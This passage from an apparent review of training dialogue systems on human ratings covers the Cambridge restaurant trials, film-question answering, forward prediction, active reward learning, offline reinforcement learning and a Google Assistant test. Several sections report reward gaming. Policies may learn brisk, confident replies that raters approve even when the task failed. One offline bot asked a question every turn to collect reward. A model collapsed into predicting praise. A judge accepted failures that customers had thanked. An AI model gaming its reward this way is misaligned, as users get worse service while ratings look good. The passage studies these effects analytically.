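These percentages correspond to about 13 failed calls for the policy trained on people, against 26 and 35 for the other two. The gap between the first two policies is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Most of the difference in reward comes from success rather than speed, since calls averaged about 6.0 turns with the first policy and 6.2 with the second. The policy with the longest simulator training did worst, and Gašić and colleagues suggest that it may have adapted too closely to the simulator. However, the difference between the two simulator policies is small enough to be chance.

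"Success" in this table means that the caller judged the call successful. The test therefore favoured the policy trained on people, which had learned from such judgements, while the simulator policies had learned to meet goals that the simulator could check. If callers tend to approve of brisk, confident calls even when the restaurant lacks a required feature, a policy trained on their ratings can learn that style, and a test that uses the same kind of rating will count the change as an improvement.

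The agreement check offers partial protection, because an approved call that failed the task earned no reward. But the researchers dropped such calls from the training data instead of counting them as failures, so training didn't penalise the policy for them. They could have applied the same check to the test calls, but they report only the callers' verdicts. The trial therefore shows that training on real callers increases approval from real callers, but not how many more of them found a restaurant that met the task.

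The project also used a simulator to choose the exploration setting, which the group then kept for the live trial. A team without a simulator would have to guess this setting or use real calls to find it. The trial does show that training the policy itself requires no simulated conversations, which matters most to a team that can borrow its settings from earlier work.

### Examples first, ratings afterwards

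Su and colleagues say that poor treatment of early callers was one reason most commercial systems of the time still used hand-written policies. To address this, they trained a small neural network on labelled conversations, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They used the same network for both stages, so it began reinforcement learning with everything it had learned from the examples.

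The researchers trained the network on two thirds of a set of 720 conversations about Cambridge restaurants. Paid testers had held these conversations with a dialogue system that already behaved well, so the network was copying another program. It learned to predict what kind of action came next (an offer, a question, a confirmation and so on), which details to offer, and what to ask about. On conversations it had not seen, it scored 97.7 out of 100 for the kind of action and 92.5 for the details, but only 87.4 for what to ask about. Su and colleagues suspect that the last score was lower because the speech recogniser worked so well in the recorded calls that the system made many offers and asked few questions.

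In simulation, learning from experience filled this gap. The researchers trained the network on a further 6,000 simulated conversations at several rates of misunderstanding. Success rose by 1 to 8 percentage points, with the largest gains generally at the high error rates, which least resembled the recorded calls. The system had learned to double-check what the caller wanted, which was rarely needed in the conversations it copied but often needed in those where it failed.

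The evidence from real callers is much weaker. After training on 200 live calls, again only those in which the rating and the task check agreed, the system's success rate rose from 94.5 to 98.2 per cent. The researchers tested each version on 110 calls, so this is a rise from 104 successes to 108, which could easily be luck. Callers' ratings of the quality of the conversation rose from 3.97 to 4.04 out of 5, with a standard error of 0.12 on each figure. Su and colleagues conclude that live learning is a viable way to adapt a system to changing conditions. Their simulations support this better than their live trial does, because a system that already succeeded in 94.5 per cent of calls had few mistakes left to learn from.

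*Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) supports the underlying idea outside dialogue. It compares models trained on recordings of experts with models trained on records of teaching interactions. When the task was to recover from a situation an expert would never get into, the interactions were strictly better training material. But such records can show how to recover, whereas a rating of 0 only indicates that something went wrong.

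### What a judgement is worth compared with an answer

If a rating is cheaper than a label but gives the system less information, developers need to know how many ratings replace one label. Li's figures allow a rough estimate. The system answered questions about films written by Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers first trained it on 1,000 questions with correct answers, and it then got 33.3 per cent of new questions right. This version answered another 10,000 questions, and workers wrote a reply to each answer. The replies ranged from simple approval ("Yep! That's when it came out.") to corrections that named the right person.

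The researchers computed the reward themselves from the known correct answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No worker gave a numerical rating. The experiment thus shows how much perfectly accurate ratings would help. For comparison, Li trained the same type of model on larger numbers of labelled questions.

| Training data after the first 1,000 labelled questions | Accuracy |
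|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.333 |
| 10,000 answers with written feedback | 0.358 |
| 10,000 answers with rewards | 0.375 |
| 10,000 answers with both | 0.441 |
| 4,000 more labelled questions | 0.429 |
| 9,000 more labelled questions | 0.476 |

Interpolating between the table's rows gives 10,000 ratings the same value as 1,000 to 2,000 further labels. Collecting ratings therefore saves money only if a rating costs less than a tenth to a fifth as much as a label. This is partly because reward-based imitation ignores wrong answers. The system was right about a third of the time, so only about 3,300 of the 10,000 answers were useful, and it could already give those answers.

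A weaker starting point makes this worse. Li recounts earlier simulations with fixed data in which imitation reached 99 per cent accuracy when half of the recorded answers were correct, but only 59 per cent when one in a hundred was. Ratings therefore help imitation least at the beginning, when labels are needed most, which is a good reason to start with a few labelled examples, as Li did and as Su and colleagues did.

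### Learning from what the teacher writes

Written feedback carries more information than a number, but the system needs a way to use it. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) proposed *forward prediction*, in which the system learns to predict the teacher's reply to its answer. In one of the scripted examples, the teacher asks who acted in *Licence to Kill*, the system says "Billy Madison", and the teacher replies that the answer is Timothy Dalton. To predict that reply, the system has to know that its answer was wrong, and ideally what the right one was.

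Li's version of the method first gives every candidate answer $\hat a$ a probability $p_{\hat a}$, just as the system does when it answers a question. It then combines the candidates into

$$o = \sum_{\hat a} p_{\hat a}\left(y_{\hat a} + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a = a]\right)$$

where $y_{\hat a}$ is a list of numbers that represents the candidate, $a$ is the answer the system actually gave, and $\beta$ is a learned marker attached only to that answer. The system predicts the teacher's reply from $o$ together with its representation of the question. If it gave an answer to which it assigns a probability of 0.9, then 90 per cent of the marker gets through, and the prediction should be approval. If it gave one with a probability of 0.05, hardly any of the marker gets through, and it should expect a correction. Training on real replies therefore pushes the probabilities towards the right answers,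 even without a single numerical reward. When the system later answers questions, it drops the prediction step and uses the probabilities alone.

On the human feedback, forward prediction alone raised accuracy only from 0.333 to 0.358. Combined with imitation, it reached 0.441, about what 5,000 additional labels would have achieved, so each written reply was worth about half a label. Most of this gain came from the text, since the combined method reached 0.431 with written feedback and no rewards. Adding the numerical rewards raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

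Tests with scripted feedback suggest that the text was valuable partly because it supplied correct answers. When the scripted teacher said only whether the answer was right or wrong, the combined method reached 0.408 with full rewards. When the teacher also gave the correct answer, it reached 0.494, at least as good as the 0.476 from 10,000 labels. Human replies, which mixed verdicts, hints and answers, produced a score in between. But a teacher who writes out the correct answer does the same work as a labeller, and Li's instructions showed the teachers that answer in advance. The experiment shows that a system can learn a lot from corrections in ordinary language, but it doesn't support the claim that judging takes less work than answering.

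Forward prediction can also fail once the system becomes good. In one simulation, accuracy over six rounds of training was 0.99, 0.96, 1.00, 0.30, 1.00 and 0.29. By the third round almost every reply was praise, so the system learned to predict praise whatever the question. It then made enough mistakes to receive criticism again, recovered, and collapsed once more. Training equally on each kind of reply fixed the problem. So did giving random answers half the time, but that would be unsuitable for real users.

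In Li's simulations, it made little difference whether the system updated after a few answers or after many. With very large batches, imitation worked without random answers, because the untrained system that produced the first batch gave answers varied enough to include many kinds of success. Accuracy rose from 0.74 in the first round to 0.98 in the sixth. Developers can therefore leave a fixed version running, collect thousands of judgements and update it afterwards, which is far easier to organize than an update after every conversation. The human experiment used a single such batch. A second round, with scripted feedback, raised one model's accuracy from 0.478 to about 0.50.

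### The labels that remained

In all of these projects, "few labels" applies only to the part of the system that learned from rewards. NJFun's designers had trained its speech recogniser and language-understanding models on example utterances from users. Su and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft recogniser, hand-written rules to interpret its output, and templates to word the replies. The 2013 Cambridge system used a hand-designed model of what callers might want and a fixed menu of 16 actions. The researchers also wrote the tasks its callers worked from, and the agreement check would have been impossible without them.

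Li's system needed a database of film facts, and the researchers tuned its settings on about 8,000 additional questions with known answers, eight times as many as in the labelled training set. A developer with only 1,000 labels in total could not have tuned it the same way. Live ratings reduced the need for examples of good decisions in these projects, but the systems still depended on labelled data or manual work to understand the caller.

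### When the model can already converse

Pretrained language models have removed much of that preparatory work, because a model trained on large amounts of text can interpret requests and write replies before it sees any labelled dialogues from the task. Developers are now more likely to lack information about what particular users want and whether they got it.

Ordinary conversations contain a lot of such information, mostly complaints. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* examined more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users repeated a request with a comment or clarification in 26.5 per cent of messages, and expressed praise in only 1.25 per cent. After the fifth turn, these amended requests made up 83 per cent of what users wrote. In a sample of 10,000, *WildReward* (2026) classed only 1 per cent of follow-up messages as positive. It also found that some complaints were unjustified,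 for instance when the model had rightly refused a request. Imitating only the praised replies, as Li's system did, would leave nearly all of this material unused.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. The feedback came from real people, but they had been talking to ChatGPT. The researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama generate new replies, so the complaints were about ChatGPT's mistakes rather than Llama's. The training therefore lacked one of the main advantages of live ratings, which is feedback on the model's own mistakes.

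The mathematics part of the study also used human labels. Simulated users pointed out faulty steps that human annotators had already marked for an existing dataset. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a working service. It trained another pretrained model with eight billion parameters on logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. The logs came from real customers, who did not rate anything. In the first stage of training, the researchers used 6,303 conversations that had ended in a purchase and rewarded the model for ranking the purchased product high in its recommendations. The reward was 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second, and progressively less further down the list. The model lost a point for an answer in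 the wrong format.

The second stage used customers' follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the recommended products did not meet a requirement they had already stated. The model wrote a reply without seeing the follow-up message. A copy of the model that did see it then assessed the reply word by word, and training moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. Like forward prediction, this method uses a customer's follow-up message to train the model on its previous reply, but it provides a signal for every word instead of one for the whole reply.

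In the test conversations, the untrained model put the purchased product first 26.8 per cent of the time. Imitating good conversations from the logs raised this to 28.7 per cent, training on purchases to 41.1 per cent, and both stages together to 42.1 per cent. The comparison puts imitation at a slight disadvantage, because the logs did not include the reasoning that this model normally writes before it answers. Still, the model clearly learned something from a few thousand outcomes that it had not learned from the examples.

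It is less certain that customers would have been happier. Another language model judged whether the new replies dealt with the customers' follow-up messages, and the share it judged successful rose from about 55 to 60 per cent. The researchers trained and tested on stored logs, so no customer saw the new recommendations. Purchases also depend on what the deployed assistant showed, so they cannot reveal a better product that the customer never saw. The study supports using real customers' behaviour in place of labels, but it did not test ratings or learning during live use.

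Other recent work again gives feedback only once, at the end of a task. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a language-model agent receives one bit of feedback, much as the Cambridge system did, but the bit comes from comparing the final database with the correct one. The paper treats this comparison as a stand-in for a customer who confirms that a problem is solved, and deliberately sets aside the unreliability of real customers.

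*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used simulated users' reactions to select training data over periods of up to a year. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. In online shopping, where the user could see what the agent had bought, the best version of this judge kept four of five agents close to the level they would have reached with knowledge of the true outcomes, but only for two weeks. The training examples stayed mostly correct, but there were too few of them, and by day 60 the agents had fallen to the level of agents that judged themselves.

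In customer service, where customers could not see whether the agent had completed the task, 80 per cent of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The judge had read those reactions correctly, but the customers did not know that anything had gone wrong, and pretraining cannot recover information they never had.

Live trials with current models are still rare. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, found no study in which a language model itself chose among a fixed set of actions in a live online loop. The closest deployments it lists are chatbots that talk freely with real users, including tutors, a health coach and a therapy bot. The Cambridge telephone calls are still among the most direct evidence available on systems that learn from people's ratings while those people are using them.

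## The teacher's workload and ways to reduce it

Giving a live rating takes more work than pressing a key, because someone has to hold the conversation first. If the developer hires testers, the main cost is paying for their time. If ordinary users rate the system, the conversations cost little extra, but the questions use up their patience, and some users get poor service while the system learns.

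### What live training costs

Suppose testers earn 15 dollars an hour, a call takes five minutes including reading the task, and pressing 1 or 0 to rate the call takes five seconds. Each call then costs 1.25 dollars, of which the rating is about two cents. Training on 500 calls costs 625 dollars, and the developer can reduce this substantially only by holding fewer calls.

Rating takes up a larger share of the work when each conversation needs many ratings. In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022), a dozen raters held about 20,000 conversations with a Google bot that talks about animals. They scored both the remarks the bot made and the ones it considered and rejected, about 75 per conversation. If each rating takes five seconds, a conversation takes more than six minutes to rate, although the bot replied only three times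 on average. Rating all the conversations would take about 2,080 hours.

Ordinary users call because they want something, so their conversations cost almost nothing to collect, but they have little reason to rate them. Su and colleagues noted in 2018 that callers often hang up as soon as they have their information, and that those who do rate the call may approve a poor one out of politeness. Paid testers may worry that their ratings will affect their pay. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, gave chatbot users buttons for voting replies up or down and told them to vote, but they voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. People put a heart on about one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot, so collecting 500 hearts would take about half a million messages.

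Low response rates also slow data collection. A service with 20 calls a day needs 25 days to collect 500 ratings if every caller rates the call, and 250 days if one in ten does. Callers talk to an unfinished policy throughout that period.

Researchers have tried predicting the ratings, asking for fewer of them, and reusing old ones. These methods reduce different parts of the workload, so the best choice depends on who the teachers are.

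### Predicting success from the conversation

The Cambridge group discarded every call in which the caller's verdict differed from the task check, which was wasteful. The callers were paid testers with no real need for a restaurant, and the group estimated that they strayed from their instructions in at least 20 per cent of calls.

*Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) replaced both the rating and the check with a neural network that judges the finished call. For each turn, the network receives 617 numbers that encode the caller's most likely intention, the belief state, the system's action and the turn number. It updates a running summary of the call at every turn and converts the final summary into a probability of success. The policy still loses one point per turn, and it earns the usual 20 points if the probability is above 0.5.

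The network learned from simulated calls, whose outcomes the simulator could check. Simulated callers mention every requirement and ask for every detail in their goal, so the system completes the task if it provides everything they ask for. The network can detect this from the conversation without knowing the goal. It should therefore rate the call about Cote as successful, even though the tester forgot to ask for the address.

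After training on 18,000 conversations, the network correctly classified more than 93 per cent of new simulated calls, including calls with more or fewer recognition errors than those it had trained on. It still did reasonably well when trained on 1,000.

The researchers then trained three policies on the network's outputs and three with the agreement check, using callers from Mechanical Turk. The network needed no ratings and used all 500 calls, while the agreement check needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. At the wage assumed above, the 350 calls saved would have cost about 440 dollars per policy.

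In 600 test calls, callers approved 89.5 per cent of calls with policies trained with rewards from the network and 84.9 per cent of calls with policies trained with the agreement check. They rated quality at 3.94 and 3.77 out of 5, respectively. Both differences are about one and a half standard errors, so the network was probably as good a source of reward as the agreement check, but the test doesn't show that it was better.

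The saving looks large partly because the agreement check wastes so many calls. A system that accepted every rating would also have learned from all 500. Compared with that system, the network saves callers a question but requires a simulator. The network also learned to identify failure from simulated callers, who mostly persist to the turn limit, so it may not recognize failure when a real caller gives up early.

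### Asking only when unsure

In 2016, Su and colleagues trained a reward model during live calls. The model needs no simulator because it learns from callers' ratings. The system asks for a rating only when the model's prediction is uncertain. This is a form of *active learning*, which means choosing which examples people should label.

The reward model is a Gaussian process, like the one that GP-Sarsa uses for its value estimates. It needs inputs of a fixed length, but calls vary in length. An encoder therefore reads 74 features of each turn, forwards and backwards, and averages its internal states $h_t$ over the $T$ turns of the call:

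$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The result, $d$, is the *dialogue embedding*, a list of 64 numbers that represents the whole call. To make the embedding informative, the researchers trained the encoder together with a decoder that had to reconstruct the features of every turn from $d$ alone. This training requires recorded calls but no ratings.

The Gaussian process then gives each call a score with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, on the assumption that similar calls have similar scores. The probability that the caller will report success is

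$$p(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The system asks for a rating if this probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85.

Suppose two calls both have a mean score of 1.5. The first resembles many calls that people have already rated, so its variance is only 0.2 and its probability of success is 0.91. The system counts it as a success without asking the caller. The second is unlike earlier calls and has a variance of 2, which lowers the probability to 0.81, so the system asks. The caller's answer then sets the reward for that call and becomes a training example for the reward model. At the start of training, the system asked after every call, and the researchers narrowed the range of probabilities that prompts a question to its final width over the first 50 calls.

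The model also allows for careless ratings. Its kernel for comparing calls is

$$k(d,d') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right) + \sigma_n^2$$

The first part has the same form as the kernel for belief states in GP-Sarsa. The *noise term* $\sigma_n^2$ applies only when the model compares a call with itself, and it represents variation in the ratings unrelated to the call. A caller would rate a call with a true score of 2 as a failure 2 per cent of the time without the noise term, and 16 per cent of the time with $\sigma_n^2 = 3$. A failure rating after an apparently good call is then less surprising, so it changes the predictions for similar calls less.

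The researchers fitted $\sigma_n$, along with $p$ and $\ell$, to the ratings collected so far. If callers often disagree about similar calls, the fitted noise increases and each rating counts for less. This works only for random error. If callers consistently approve calls in which they forgot part of the task, their ratings agree with each other, so the fitted noise doesn't increase and the mistaken ratings aren't discounted.

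### What 150 ratings achieved

Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward, training three policies with each. Callers from Mechanical Turk answered the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The table gives figures per policy, with success as judged by the callers.

| Source of reward | Calls held | Ratings used in training | Extra data needed | Success in calls 400–500 |
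|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that agree with the task check | about 700 | about 700 | a set task for each call | 85.0% |
| Every rating | 500 | 500 | none | 90.7% |
| Network trained in simulation | 500 | none | 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0% |
| Ratings requested when unsure | 500 | about 150 | 8,565 recorded calls | 91.7% |

The last three rows do not differ significantly, so requesting 70 per cent fewer ratings made no measurable difference. The researchers then continued two of the systems to 850 calls. Between calls 500 and 850, the system that requested ratings only when uncertain succeeded in 90.9 per cent of calls, compared with 87.1 per cent for the system that used every rating. The first system requested 454 ratings over its three runs, which totalled 2,550 calls. Since each run had used about 150 ratings by the 500th call, the system must have requested very few after that.

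The system with fewer ratings did better, and Su and colleagues think this is because the noise term protected it from inconsistent callers. This is plausible, but they did not test a version without the noise term, so the improvement could also come from the way the model pools similar calls.

The reported significance test may also overstate how certain the difference is. The standard errors of about one percentage point match those expected from 1,050 independent calls, so they leave out variation between policies. With three policies per method, one unlucky run could account for part of the gap.

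The reward model also overestimated success. The system relied on its own prediction in 2,096 calls, 204 of which callers considered failures. The model identified only 52 per cent of these failures and counted the other 98 or so as successes, wrongly giving the policy 20 points for each. It never classified a successful call as a failure. Its overall accuracy of 95 per cent is only a modest improvement on the 90 per cent that a model would achieve by always predicting success.

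The embedding probably explains many of the missed failures. In a plot of 650 recorded calls, call length stood out as one of the main features. Failed calls of more than 15 turns lay close together, but other failed calls were scattered among the successes. A short call that ends with the wrong restaurant can look much like a short call that ends with the right one. If the model is confident about such a call, the system doesn't ask the caller for the rating that would correct the model.

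Another limitation is that the system relied on 8,565 recorded calls from earlier trials with paid testers, 17 times the number of training calls. The reward model learned from scratch, but its embedding was trained beforehand on these recordings, which a new service would not have.

In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues tried training the embedding on 1,000 simulated calls with known outcomes instead of archived calls. This embedding helped the policy learn slightly faster at first, but after 300 calls the two embeddings performed similarly. The researchers designed the 74 features to apply to other subjects too, for example by recording that the system asked for a detail but not which one. Recordings from an existing service might therefore help a new one, although all these calls were about restaurants.

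Active learning saves very little money with paid testers, because all 500 calls still take place. At the wage assumed earlier, collecting 350 fewer ratings saves about seven dollars. The method is more useful for a public service, where the calls happen anyway and each question imposes on the caller. However, Su and colleagues tested it with paid testers. Ordinary callers might hang up before the question, leaving the system with no rating to learn from.

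### Choosing which replies people rate

The Cambridge system decides after each call whether to ask for a rating. A language model can write several replies to the same message, so developers can also choose which replies a person sees. Asghari and colleagues used their reward model's uncertainty to choose replies, and needed about 90 per cent fewer judgements than offline training, compared with a 70 per cent reduction in Cambridge.

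However, they used a model in place of human raters, and it compared two replies at a time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) points out that real users will usually judge only the one output they are shown.

Showing a user the reply that the system is least sure about may give a more informative rating, but that reply may also be worse than the one the system would normally have given. The Cambridge method avoids this conflict because asking a question after a call does not change the service the caller received. A developer who pays people to compare replies can ignore the conflict, but on a public service, users may get worse replies so that the system needs fewer ratings.

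### Reusing stored ratings

Offline learning lets developers test the agent before the public talks to it. Kreutzer and colleagues describe offline learning as the usual choice for commercial language systems, since some users give misleading or abusive feedback and a live update could immediately make the system worse.

Offline reinforcement learning lets developers reuse conversations. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* collected chats between people and more than 40 dialogue models. After removing profanity and invalid messages, the researchers used the remaining 45,179 exchanges to train bots on eight different rewards. One reward came from users' votes, and others from signs such as laughter or positive language. Trying another reward required no new training conversations, although people still had to talk to the finished bots to evaluate them.

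An offline agent cannot check its guesses. The algorithms in these studies are forms of Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the highest estimated value among the actions that could follow. Suppose the agent can choose among 20,000 words, all worth 0 points, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 4. An agent that learns live would try that word, get less reward than it expected and lower its estimate. Offline, the error remains and also inflates its estimates for the words that lead up to that one. The agent ends up preferring the words it has the least information about.

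Jaques and colleagues saw this happen with a bot trained this way. It asked a question every turn, because questions earned a reward, and filled every reply to the maximum length. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

Their remedy was to penalize the bot for straying from the original language model, which had learned from film dialogue and online discussions before any reinforcement learning. For each word $a$ in context $s$, the bot maximizes

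$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a|s) - \log \pi(a|s)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $p$ is the probability under the original model, $\pi$ is the probability under the new policy, and $c$ sets the relative weight of the reward. If both probabilities are 0.5, there is no penalty. If the new policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 where the original gave it 0.01, the penalty is $\log(0.5/0.01) = 3.9$. The word then needs $3.9c$ points of reward to break even. Averaged over the words the policy chooses, the penalty is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

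The researchers also made the value estimates more cautious. They calculated each estimate several times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest result. This most reduces the estimates that vary a lot between calculations, which are unreliable.

In the 2020 study, 80 Mechanical Turk workers rated the bots on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of up to 35 points. The original model, before any reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. Among the bots trained on a combination of rewards, the one using ordinary Q-learning without the penalty scored 8.7 and the best one with the penalty scored 12.2, so the penalty prevented about half of the drop in score. Penalized bots trained on a single reward did better, and the best of them, which was rewarded for avoiding repetition, scored 15.5. The difference between 15.5 and 16.0 is too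 small to be meaningful, but none of the bots trained on human feedback scored higher than the original model.

The penalized bots trained on the combination got more laughter and positive language from people than the original did, but they also repeated themselves more. The researchers suspect that there were too few stored conversations, so the bots kept returning to the narrow range of exchanges that had earned high rewards. The experiment shows that offline training can increase the reward, but this combination was a poor guide to what people wanted from a conversation.

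Both studies conclude that inferred signals work better than votes because votes are rare. The evidence is mixed. In 2019, a bot trained on votes scored 13.0, compared with 15.4 for one trained on users' positive and negative language. In 2020, with three times as many stored exchanges, the bot trained on votes scored 14.5 and the one trained on language scored 14.4. Votes are hard to collect, but the 2020 result does not suggest that training on them produces a worse bot.

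### Replies that nobody has tried

A store of ratings covers only what the old agent said. If the old agent sometimes varied its replies, developers can correct for its habits by weighting each rating by

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that the old agent gave reply $y$ to message $x$, and $\pi$ is the probability under the new policy. If the old agent gave a reply 10 per cent of the time and the new one would give it 50 per cent of the time, its rating counts five times.

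Kreutzer and colleagues point out that most commercial systems always give their most likely reply, to avoid showing users worse ones. The stored records then contain no alternatives to compare. Weighting cannot show how people would have reacted to a reply that no one received, and earlier theoretical work cited in their paper shows that learning from such records is impossible in general without some exploration.

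In practice, the teacher does not have to rate every possible reply. Different replies share words, so a system can learn from many rated sentences which words suit which contexts. A reward model can also estimate ratings for replies the teacher has not rated. Kreutzer and colleagues report that a translation system improved significantly with a reward model trained on only a few hundred ratings. Most of their evidence comes from translation and from turning questions into database queries, which both usually allow fewer acceptable outputs than open conversation. A reward model's estimates may be less reliable in conversation, where replies may be very different from any in its training data.

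### A test on Google Assistant

Cohen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by limiting what the agent could say. Their bot starts when someone asks Google Assistant about an animal, for instance what a lion sounds like. At each step, separate programs propose up to 30 remarks, such as a fact, a sound, a quiz or a question about what to hear next. The agent chooses one remark per step and combines one to four of them into a reply. Even if it overestimates a remark's value, the user still hears a sensible sentence.

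The raters talked to an existing version of the bot, then scored its remarks from −3 to 7, excluding 0. Negative scores were for remarks that ignored a question, did not fit the context or repeated something. The existing bot used supervised learning to choose the remark with the best immediate score. The new agents used Q-learning to maximize the sum of present and future scores, with later scores counting somewhat less.

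Q-learning used only the scores for remarks the bot had made, 150,000 of the 1.5 million. Most of the new agents still relied indirectly on the scores for rejected remarks, because they took their summary of the conversation from a supervised model trained on the full set. The tenfold reduction therefore overstates how much rating work these agents saved.

The researchers tested the agents first with raters, who scored 200 complete conversations per agent on the same scale, and then with the public. In the live test, from December 2021 to January 2022, eight new agents each served a small share of Google Assistant users, while another group of the same size got the existing bot. For some of the new agents, a penalty lowered the estimated value of remarks the existing bot was unlikely to choose. The table compares three of the new agents. The live figures are changes relative to the existing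 bot, which the raters scored at 5.67.

| | No penalty | With penalty | With penalty, language model retrained as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' average score | 5.17 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Conversation length | +30% | +3.6% | −0.7% |
| Thanks and praise | +32% | +42% | −6% |
| "Stop", "shut up" and similar | −18% | −7% | +27% |
| Refusals of the bot's suggestions | +112% | +75% | +41% |

The raters gave their lowest score to the agent that the researchers judged most successful with the public, and their highest to the one that did worst. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the raters' scores varied so much. But if the reported margins are standard deviations, the difference between 5.17 and 6.53 is about seven standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

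The raters and users seem to have wanted different things. The raters may have judged mainly whether each remark fitted the previous one, and they might carry on after an awkward moment that would make a real user leave. The agent the raters liked best rarely changed the subject or offered a different kind of content. The agent without the penalty took more risks. It ended 20 per cent more of its turns with a question, which gave users more chances to refuse but also more ways to continue.

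Longer conversations may not be better for a user who only wanted to hear a lion. The reward also favoured them, because every suitable remark earned points and no turn lost any. With the discount used for this agent, ten remarks rated 5 are worth about 40 points, and five are worth about 23. The changes in praise and complaints are better evidence that users were happier, although other responses were more than ten times as common. By that measure, the agent with the penalty also did well, with the largest increase in praise and fewer complaints than the existing bot.

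Stored ratings let Google train all these agents without exposing the public to their early mistakes, but the raters could not reliably tell which agent to release. If Google had relied on the raters' scores alone, it would have chosen the agent that led 27 per cent more users to say things like "stop" or "shut up".

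## How the rating scale affects the reward

The rating scale limits which differences between replies an agent can learn from, and it brings assumptions into the reward that the rater never sees. The Cambridge callers could report only that a call had succeeded or failed, while visitors rated the talking robot in the shopping mall from 1 to 7 and Google's raters scored remarks from −3 to 7. Researchers have studied the effects of the scale mostly outside dialogue, in machine translation, judgements of paintings and single answers from language models.

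### Four kinds of judgement

A binary rating is quick to give and requires few assumptions. If 70 per cent of the people who hear a reply approve of it, its average reward is 0.7, the chance of approval. However, a call that barely succeeded earns the same reward as an excellent one.

A five- or six-point scale can show finer differences, but the designer has to assign a number to each rating, usually in equal steps. Suppose the Cambridge group had made ratings of 1 to 5 worth 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, less one point per turn as before. The agent would take up to five extra turns to raise a rating by one step, whether from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5. It would also learn a risky policy that earns a 5 in 60 per cent of calls and a 1 in the rest, worth 12 points on average, rather than a safe policy that always earns a 3, worth 10. But if a 3 means that the caller got everything with a little trouble,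 it might be worth 16 points, and the safe policy would be better. The designer can't tell from the ratings which numbers are right. The mall robot's designers avoided the problem by counting 6 and 7 as successes and everything else as failures, but their robot could not learn that a 5 is better than a 1.

Free numerical ratings let people give any number they like. This allows the finest distinctions, but each rater has to invent a unit of measurement and remember it.

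In a pairwise judgement, the rater picks the better of two replies. The usual way to turn these choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. If 75 per cent of raters choose A, its reward is 1.1 higher than B's, and if 99 per cent do, it is 4.6 higher. The model thus treats agreement among raters as strength of preference. If nearly everyone finds A slightly better, the gap comes out as large as if nearly everyone found B useless. Comparisons also determine only differences. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so a developer can't tell whether both replies were good or both were bad.

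Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, measured how much effort three rating methods require from the rater. They had 600 crowd workers judge ten well-known paintings by giving each one to five stars, by giving each any positive whole number, and by choosing between the paintings in every possible pair. Each worker then saw the three rankings, without knowing which method had produced each one, and picked the one that best matched their taste. Leaving out ties, 243 workers picked the ranking from pairs, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from whole numbers.

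Rating with freely chosen numbers took the longest per question, and many workers found it hard to settle on a scale. Star ratings and pairwise comparisons were both quick per question, but ten paintings require 45 comparisons and only ten star ratings, so comparisons took the most time overall. Star ratings were at a disadvantage in producing a ranking, because ten paintings rated on five levels must include ties. Comparisons are even harder to collect in a live conversation, because a user has to read two replies at every turn, and a caller can't make the same call twice to compare the results.

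### Coarse steps, spread and skew

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested how much three common features of human ratings slow learning. They trained systems to translate German and Chinese talks into English, using an algorithm related to REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Each system translated about 165,000 sentences and received one simulated rating for each. The researchers produced these ratings without human raters by using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference translation. They treated the BLEU score as the true quality $s$, distorted it to resemble a human rating $s'$, and used $s'$ as the reward.

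The first distortion is coarseness, which they modelled by rounding:

$$s' = \frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

A translation's true score $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and is rounded to the nearest of $g+1$ evenly spaced scores, where $g$ is the number of steps. With $g = 5$, translations with true scores of 0.32 and 0.48 both get 0.4, so the system can't learn from these ratings that one is better. With $g = 1$, both get 0, while a translation with a true score of 0.52 gets 1.

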